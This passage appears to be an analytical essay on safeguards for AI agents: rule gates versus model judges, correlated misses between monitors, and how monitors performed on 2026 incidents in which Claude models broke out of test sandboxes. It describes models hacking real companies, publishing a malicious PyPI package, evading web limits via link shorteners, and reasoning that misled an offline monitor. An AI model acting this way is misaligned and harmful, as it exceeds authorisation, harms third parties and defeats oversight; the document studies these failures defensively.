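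PolicyGuide offers no guarantee, however. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the call and advises the agent, but it then stops blocking until the customer's next message. If the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call, the call goes through. The system also lets calls through when the second model has an error. It costs about 40 cents per conversation and makes each one more than five times as long. That may be worthwhile for a complicated repair, but a gate that reads a booking record is a much better way to check whether a ticket is refundable.

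### A rule can be exact and still wrong

The baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' experiment gave the same wrong answer every time. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their system decides whether an agent may install a tool, and later whether the agent may use it for a given task. They gave the same facts about each tool to logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model.

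The test included eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. With evidence from the tools' descriptions and from trial runs, all three methods judged 14 of the 16 correctly. Adding facts from the tools' source code made all three less accurate. The logical rules and the language model each rejected two harmless tools, and the scoring program rejected five. One of the rejected tools lets an agent control a computer's terminal. Its code looks dangerous because it can run commands and capture the screen, but the tool is meant to do both.

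In 20 further tool-use scenarios, all three methods were right every time. Ravindran and Deochake had designed the rules and the scenarios together, so the perfect scores mean little. When they removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt, its score fell to 75%. Much of the benefit came from working out the rules, whichever mechanism applied them. The mechanism matters more under attack, when a model may misapply even a complete policy, as auto mode did in Tether's tests.

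Rules that are each reasonable can also conflict. In an example from Baracaldo, one rule forbids an agent from sending emails and another requires it to message an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Hospitals have long had "break the glass" rules for such conflicts, which let an emergency doctor open the records of a patient who isn't hers. Those rules work because somebody anticipated the emergency; when a conflict is unforeseen, a rule system can only apply its default.

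### Evidence that would settle the question for one requirement

A company can first test a requirement by having several people who know the business each judge whether the agent broke it in the same past cases. If they agree after seeing only the database records, a program can probably make the same decision. If they agree only after reading the conversation, the company needs a model, a person or a confirm button. If they still disagree, the company hasn't decided what it wants, so nobody can tell whether a rule or a model is applying the requirement correctly.

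A fair comparison would test a rule and a model on new cases written by someone who had seen neither, and give both the same facts. Few experiments so far come close. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates for the tasks they tested them on, and Tether's developers refined its policy on their own benchmarks. The comparison also needs two controls: an agent with the same rules stated forcefully in its prompt, which Reddy and colleagues didn't test, and an agent that only has to reconsider each action, which was enough for gpt-oss-120b.

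Both kinds of error have to count. The cancellation gate's 161 correct rejections show that it rarely blocks legitimate work, but not how many forbidden changes the gates let through. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If a check makes no mistakes in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that makes such a record 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

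For 161 rejections, that is about 1.9%. The real uncertainty is larger because many came from repeated runs of the same tasks.

Rules are the better choice where a single failure would be a disaster. To show that a model misses fewer than one in 1,000 forbidden database deletions, testers would need about 3,000 attempted deletions without a miss, and an attacker could still find a kind of attempt they hadn't tried. With an access rule, engineers can inspect the permissions and check that no other route to the database exists. They have nothing comparable to inspect for flattery, so the best available evidence is how often the model agrees with careful human judges, compared with how often the judges agree with each other.

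## Whether a safeguard must be independent of the system it protects

Engineers disagree about how separate a safeguard should be from the AI system it protects. Some think a check that shares a machine, a model or an administrator with the system can fail at the same time and for the same reason. If the online shop runs its agent and its refund check on one server under one account, a single stolen password compromises both. Others think a check needs to be close to the system to get good information quickly. A check inside the harness can use the customer's complaint, while the payment provider receives little more than an amount and an account number.

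In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that use large models to see, plan and move need guardrails separate from those models. In their design, every plan and command has to pass a guardrail before it reaches the motors. They argue that the guardrail should not share parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and should share as little training data as possible, because shared data could give both the same errors. It should read explicit outputs, such as planned routes and motor commands, and not rely on the model's internal representations unless the system exposes them.

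An activation probe depends on the model it protects because it reads the model's internal activations. This let Cunningham and colleagues check every token with almost no extra computation. They suggest integrating the two more closely by letting a classifier's signals influence the model's choice of words as it writes.

Speed also matters in a robot's safeguards. A large model may recognize that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues add a fast physical check just before the motors, which can make the robot act cautiously until the model has decided.

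### Five kinds of dependence

Much of the disagreement comes from using "independent" for several different properties. A safeguard can depend on the system around it in at least five ways:

- *On the path:* the check covers only the actions that pass through it. A refund limit in a gateway does nothing if the agent also has a password for the payment provider.
- *On information:* someone else supplies what the check reads. If the agent fills in the "manager approved" field, the check depends on the agent's honesty.
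- *On privilege:* the agent has enough access to change the check, its settings or its records.
- *On judgement:* the check makes the same mistakes as the model. A reviewing model may find a forged invoice as convincing as the agent did.
- *On administration:* the people who run the AI system can also switch off the check.

A safeguard can be independent of the system it protects in one respect but not in another. The monitor Tether runs on the same machine as the agent commands it traces, but the agent shouldn't be able to alter it. The agent can't alter a reviewing model on another company's servers either, but that model may have the same blind spots as the agent.

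| Safeguard | Path | Information | Privilege | Judgement | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Covers every request on the provider's servers, but only some calls as a library | Text from users, outsiders and the model | Safe on the provider's servers, exposed in code the agent can edit | Often a language model, so overlap is likely | Programmer, gateway administrator or provider |
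| Activation probe | Covers all text from an engine that runs it | The guarded model's own activations | The agent normally can't reach the engine, but might alter its activations | Detects only what the model represents | Whoever runs the engine |
| Reviewing model | Covers only logged sessions | A log that the agent partly writes | Exposed if the agent can edit the log or start unlogged copies | Overlap is likely, even between companies | Whoever runs the logging |
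| Fixed rules | Strong if there is no other route to the resource | Records of actions, plus labels that people assign | Safe outside the sandbox, exposed inside the agent's own program | Little overlap with the model, but shares its authors' oversights | Host administrator or policy editor |
| Hardware control | Covers all work on that chip, but can't single out an action | A signal from a detector elsewhere | Software can't change the circuits | Depends on the detector | Holder of the trigger, or the chip's owner |

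The choice is fairly simple for the path and privilege columns, because nobody benefits from a route around the check or from an agent that can edit it. The only reason to accept either is that preventing it takes work. The information column involves a trade-off, because the agent's reasoning and messages are the richest evidence of what it is doing but also the easiest for it to falsify. One solution is to give the check facts that the agent didn't write, such as the booking records that the airline gates read.

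Parts of a safeguard can also share information while keeping separate authority. In a thought experiment from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it still held the pan. In their design, the monitor instead responds to the danger by setting a safety zone of 1 metre around the child, rather than the 0.3 metres that would prevent a collision. The physical check can enforce that zone in real time, so the robot slows down and takes the pan somewhere else. The paper reports no tests.

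### What overlapping misses cost

Suppose that one check misses a fraction $p_1$ of harmful actions, another misses a fraction $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss $1\% + 9\%\rho$ of attacks. Independent checks have $\rho=0$, so both miss 1%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and the second check catches 45% of what gets past the first, instead of 90%. The second check is still worth having, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 10 misses in every 1,000 attacks and get 55.

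*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two filters failing together. If a user writes a request in transliterated Telugu, the input filter may fail to parse it, and the output filter may fail for the same reason. Miss rates that developers measured in English are therefore a poor guide to how well the pair would work in India.

A low correlation between two checks' misses doesn't prove that the checks complement each other. If one misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, the correlation $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.23. At that value, the weaker check misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no further cases.

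The formula also assumes that both checks receive the same input, but in a real stack, one safeguard may change the text before the next one gets it. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around a small open model. The estimate from testing each one alone was that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. It also let through more attacks than the separate tests had suggested. A company therefore has to test the assembled stack.

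### How often checks miss the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap among checks on agents' actions. It tested five checks, a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges, on 560 actions that a check should block.

The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both did miss. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions), a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above.

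Yang also calculates how many independent checks each pair is worth:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}.$$

For these two judges, $n$ is about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent check would. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent checks, and the patterns combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

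A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught no action that any three of the judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own but caught a few that three judges had missed. It therefore makes sense to choose a second check by testing it on the actions the first one missed.

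How much more the rules catch than another judge also depends on how uncertain cases are counted. Yang added the rules, and separately a fourth judge, to every possible group of three judges. If a referral to a human counts as stopping the action, the rules caught 31 cases that the judges had missed and a fourth judge caught 21. If a referral counts as a miss, because nobody may be there to handle it, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge 22.

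The figures for the patterns are probably too favourable. Their developers had tuned or corrected them on two of the three collections of test cases, and the patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the third. The tests also included no attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. The overlap between judges is more convincing because it also appeared with a judge from a third company. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, arises because some cases are hard for any judge, but a shared miss does the same damage to the company using the judges whatever its cause.

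Using a second judge from a different provider may help less than it seems to. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers made correlated errors and judges preferred text they had generated themselves.

Checks that use different kinds of evidence seem to overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe and two text classifiers gave to recorded attacks. The two classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and one of the classifiers did. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All three had similar training data, so the most likely explanation is that the probe reads activations and the classifiers read text. The researchers chose each check's weight using the same attacks on which they tested the combination, which inflates the result,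 but equal weights worked almost as well.

This result counts against the view that a safeguard is always better when it is further from the model, since the probe, the check closest to the model, added the most to a text classifier. But it shows only that the probe and the classifier make different errors, not that the probe is independent of the model, whose misunderstandings it shares.

Attackers who adapt can also make safeguards fail together. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.93, where chance is 0.5. It blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attacking software was designed to search for wording that the probe would score as harmless. The models were small and dated from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But Cunningham and colleagues compared their checks on previously recorded attacks,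 and someone attacking both checks at once might find more prompts that evade both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards with clearly more overlap than two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Their best safeguard, a text classifier, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but another attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the effort. A correlation or miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore not hold for another.

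### Tools that were chosen to be different

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an assumption companies often make, that different-looking tools will catch different problems. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example is a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company's target is a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months.

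The company plans to check the agent's code with several automated tools that use different detection methods and run where the agent can't change anything. The safety case for this plan includes the objection that the tools are "assumed to be diverse because they were chosen to be". If they miss the same flaws, several tools catch no more than one would. The safety case therefore calls for measuring whether the tools miss the same flaws, which nobody has done yet.

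The agent can also create the overlap if it helps write the testing tools, because its blind spots may end up in both the code and the tests. Barrett and colleagues don't count such a tool towards diversity, and require another that the agent didn't help write. This matters in ordinary companies too, because coding agents now write many of the tests for their own work.

Human reviewers can also become dependent on the agent if they read its explanation before its code. In the safety case, two people review each change that affects safety. Neither can be the engineer who prompted the agent, and neither sees the agent's explanation on the first reading. The agent's short description of a change may still steer their attention. Barrett and colleagues propose a trial that gives the explanation to one group of reviewers but not to another, and compares how many faults each group catches.

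The exercise also distinguishes between forbidding the agent to do something and making it impossible. The company's policy bars the agent from the safety case and the review process, but no mechanism enforces this yet, so a violation might go unnoticed. The robot's physical limits, by contrast, are meant to hold no matter what the code does. The exercise identifies ways independence can fail, but it can't show how often they occur, because the company is fictional and hasn't collected its evidence.

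Kim and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their own proposal. A guardrail built on a large model may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods with the model it guards, even if different companies made them. They call for ways to measure this dependence. Until engineers can measure it, it is better to pair a model-based check with a rule or a physical limit than with a second model, wherever the requirement is strict enough to allow one.

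### Outside checks on the people in charge

A company can put a safeguard out of its agent's reach, but someone at the company usually still has permission to switch it off. A manager facing a deadline may do so, and the people who would notice may report to that manager.

Renting a safeguard from another company shifts this dependence to the provider. When Yang requested one version of a judge, the provider supplied a different version for 50 of 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those 50, the switch was visible only in a field that named the model answering each call, so a company that didn't save that field would have missed it.

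The main current attempt to bring in outsiders is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what the companies should have under the accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

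In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

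The order of the deadlines is a problem because auditors may arrive a month before there are standards to audit against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety claims, with deep access to non-public information, combined with continuing evaluation against relevant standards. It describes meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them as essential. It also warns that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. An auditor hired by the company to apply the company's own standards is more independent than an internal team but still depends on the company for access and future work.

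An auditor with enough access could examine all five kinds of dependence. The auditor could test the path by comparing a list of every running agent with the sessions in the log, which might expose gaps like those that outside reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring. The auditor could test privilege by trying to edit the check from the agent's account, and information by tracing who writes each record that the check reads. Exposing several checks to the same simulated incidents would show how many incidents they all miss. The auditor could also find out who can switch off each safeguard, and whether doing so alerts anyone outside that person's team.

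Even a perfect score on planted incidents would be little evidence about kinds of incident that nobody planted. The result also applies only to the system as it was during the audit. In Barrett and colleagues' safety case, any change to the agent's model, harness or permissions triggers a new round of tests, and the agent may only propose code until the tests pass. An auditor who visits once a year can't test that often, so a company would have to repeat most of the tests itself and let the auditor inspect the results.

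## How safeguards performed when AI agents reached real systems in 2026

Between January and July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during security exercises. The incidents were not staged to test safeguards, so they are evidence of how safeguards cope with unexpected failures. Four incidents are too few to give reliable rates.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, which took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside company that helps test Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the fourth, which also involved Irregular.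 Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts set no limits on where the model could search.

- *Claude Opus 4.7* mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name. It did this in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
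- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model went on to access a security company's database.
- *An internal research model* lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then broke into another company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
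- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it broke into a third party's system.

Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

### The safeguards around the exercises

Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests in its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. Its offline review generally covered only a sample of transcripts. The models still had their safety training, but only the environment's configuration was meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic later admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

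The network was the best place to detect the problem. No model was supposed to reach the internet, so any connection to a public address was a violation, and software could have flagged the connection without understanding the exercise. Higher in the stack, the evidence was harder to interpret. A text filter or an activation probe could have detected hacking from the start, but hacking was the assigned task. A reviewing model could have flagged the names of real companies in the log, but practice environments often contain realistic details.

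The affected organisations had even less information. According to Anthropic, the two it managed to contact in July had not detected the activity. PyPI's automated security system, however, removed the malicious package within an hour without any information about the model or the exercise. By then the 15 machines had installed it, though Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware.

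### The search for cases

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and had identified three incidents by the next day.

The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident because the AI agent running it missed a set of transcripts from exercises that had also had internet access. Anthropic relied on an agent because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had too many transcripts to go through by hand. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate.

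Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agents' logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It used a cascade in which an initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

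This is reassuring, but the only direct check on the search is that it found four incidents Anthropic already knew about. By the same 5% test as for the airline's cancellation gate, finding all four is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 53%. The initial scan would also have missed any transcript whose text contained no sign of internet access.

### Testing the monitors on the recorded incidents

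Anthropic next tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. It left out the Opus 4.6 case, which it had found much later and had not yet studied as closely. The percentages below, included where Anthropic gives them, are the shares of turns or actions that each monitor flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
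| Cyber classifiers from released models | Blocked (over 40%) | Blocked (over 40%) | Blocked (over 40%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked (66%) | Mostly allowed (7%) | Blocked (55%) |
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | Missed (about 1%) | Caught | Caught (about 50%) |
| Offline monitor, without chain of thought | About 50% | No flags | Not reported |

The live blocking monitors have the best record, but Anthropic built them after the July disclosures to catch this kind of behaviour. Anthropic says they catch it reliably but gives no figures for detection or false alarms. A monitor that stopped every hacking exercise would also have caught all three incidents. Establishing how good the new monitors are would require running them on incidents their developers hadn't seen and counting how many legitimate exercises they interrupt.

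The cyber classifiers' perfect score is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with a released model, but no evidence that the classifiers can distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions separately, the classifiers flagged many that came before the models had reached the internet. The classifiers would therefore have stopped an exercise that stayed inside its sandbox just as quickly. Anthropic doesn't use them in these exercises because their flag rate is so high.

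Auto mode is designed to make that distinction, since it compares each action with what the user asked for. It did this fairly well in two cases and badly in the third, the internal model's run. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode is instructed not to block an exercise's intended activities. Anthropic had said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but for auto mode this was true of only two of the three incidents.

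A replay also can't fully show what would have happened, because a block changes what the model does next. In a limited number of trials, Anthropic let the models continue from the point of a block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The internal model rarely resumed its attack, but only 7% of its actions were blocked, so it could have done a lot of harm before a block stopped it.

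### A monitor misled by the agent's reasoning

The offline monitor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, without the chain of thought, it flagged about half the actions.

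This supports the choice made in auto mode, which also withholds the agent's reasoning. The internal model's case is evidence against that choice, because the monitor raised an alarm only when it could see the model's reasoning, which described the harm. It found nothing to flag in the actions alone. Removing the reasoning from every review would therefore have caught one missed incident but missed this one. In this small test, a company that ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigated a flag from either, would have caught all three incidents, though it would also have had more false alarms to review.

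The incident log contained evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated a result as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. When PyPI's users began installing the package, for example, it described them as actors in the exercise.

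This comparison is more useful for the dispute about independence than the monitor's score is. The offline monitor was a different model from the agent, but it still went wrong because it had read the agent's account. Copies of the agent did much better when they had only the tool results. The two tests used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that separating a reviewer from the agent's account can matter more than using a different model.

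Anthropic's staff, like the monitor, relied on the models' written reasoning, which was unreliable evidence. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

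Mythos 5 mentioned the simulation in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), a natural language autoencoder produced a description of the model's activations that suggested the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions.

### Instructions that wore off

The prompts in the four exercises falsely stated that the model had no internet access, when they needed to instruct it not to access the internet. A model that has read that it has no access can conclude that anything it reaches must be simulated. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if a connection works. For this reason, Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions. It also asks them to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.

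Anthropic's experiments show that clear instructions help. When it replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model took some action against the real company in about 69% of the replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data and changed nothing. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and its behaviour changed because it learned that nobody had authorised the attack.

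But the effect can fade quickly. Anthropic also replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run had 1,881 actions. A scope rule at the beginning might have kept the model from starting down that path, but these replays don't test that. Once it had started, the model ignored the reminder more often than not after three more turns of its own activity. Because it followed the same words when they were recent, this is some of the clearest evidence against relying on rules in a prompt.

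A network rule that blocks outside connections doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer. Software can enforce a strict requirement like "no internet access", so the incidents support the engineers who want fixed rules for such cases. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

They also show that a fixed rule works only if it is installed correctly. Both companies thought the rule was in place, and neither had checked. Correct settings aren't always enough, as OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Some tests also need internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 live access and the model took unauthorised actions. Evaluators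 can sometimes use a list of permitted addresses in such tests, but if they can't name the targets in advance, they need a monitor that can determine what is in scope.

### The repairs

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests, while it added more layers of safeguards. By default, these tests must now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

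The keys that let software call the model have to stay outside the sandbox. Otherwise, an agent that escaped could take a key and start a copy of itself somewhere the exercise's monitors don't cover.

The PyPI case shows why Anthropic's new live classifier has to act before a tool call runs. Once the package was public, other people's machines installed it automatically, so even a review that finished within the hour would have come too late. Outside evaluators should run a live monitor too. Anthropic has also added an offline classifier for its internal use of Claude, with instructions written for incidents like these.

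Evaluators should now also confirm that a task is solvable before they start, which takes almost no effort. In three of the four incidents, the model searched elsewhere after it lost its target or failed to find the hidden information there. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and allowed it to quit a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

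Anthropic has changed its training as well. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the other, which employees found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both figures may be too high, because the test software was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded the setting was simulated was correct. Even so, Mythos 5.1 overstepped often enough that it still needs a working sandbox.

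The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the shared partner makes this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The open connection was a common cause, but when Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it also found various sandbox configuration errors that models had used, though no outside systems were compromised as a result. Changing partners would therefore not have been enough. The new practices also rely partly on outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has asked to commit to them, but a commitment doesn't stop anyone from starting a test in an unchecked sandbox.

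### Unintended actions on real websites

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases, which did less harm but are harder to prevent with a sealed network. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

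Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents. They are therefore consistent with its September statement that it had found nothing else as serious, and they show that the result of a search depends on how severe a case must be to count.

In the link-shortening case, as in the `ping` attack on Claude Code, the rule seems to have restricted the wrong thing. A shortener gives a page a second address, so a limit based on the requested address may not apply to the page behind it. A better rule would check the final destination. Form submissions are harder to control. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one was an invented tip to the police. A network proxy may be unable to distinguish that tip from a harmless search, since both can be text sent to a permitted website.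 Blocking the tip while allowing ordinary forms requires some judgement about what the text means and whether anyone asked for it to be sent.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a blunter rule. This is reasonable for tests, which can often use copies of websites, although that makes them less realistic. It would be a poor solution for employees and customers who use Claude because it can work on the web. Their options are narrower rules, such as asking a person before any form goes to a government site, or a reviewing model that will sometimes be wrong.

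### What outsiders have been able to check

Nearly all the evidence about how the monitors performed comes from Anthropic, which built them, chose the test and graded the results. Anthropic has published much that reflects badly on it, including the offline monitor's miss and the full Mythos 5 transcript, which makes its account more credible than a list of successes would be. But it relied heavily on language models to classify the transcripts and couldn't check all the labels by hand.

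METR's investigation could test that account. Under the agreement Anthropic described in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first phase was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report was much narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the risk report itself, so they couldn't establish whether Anthropic's monitors work. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

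METR had greater access in its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI without payment and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. It also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. A spoofed transcript can mislead any reviewer who relies on it, whether a person, the same model or another company's model.

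Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents, so Anthropic's transcripts are probably a better record than OpenAI's were. The safest check is still to compare them with records the agent can't write. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. A log kept outside the sandbox would have recorded the connections to PyPI as they happened, even when the model described PyPI as simulated.
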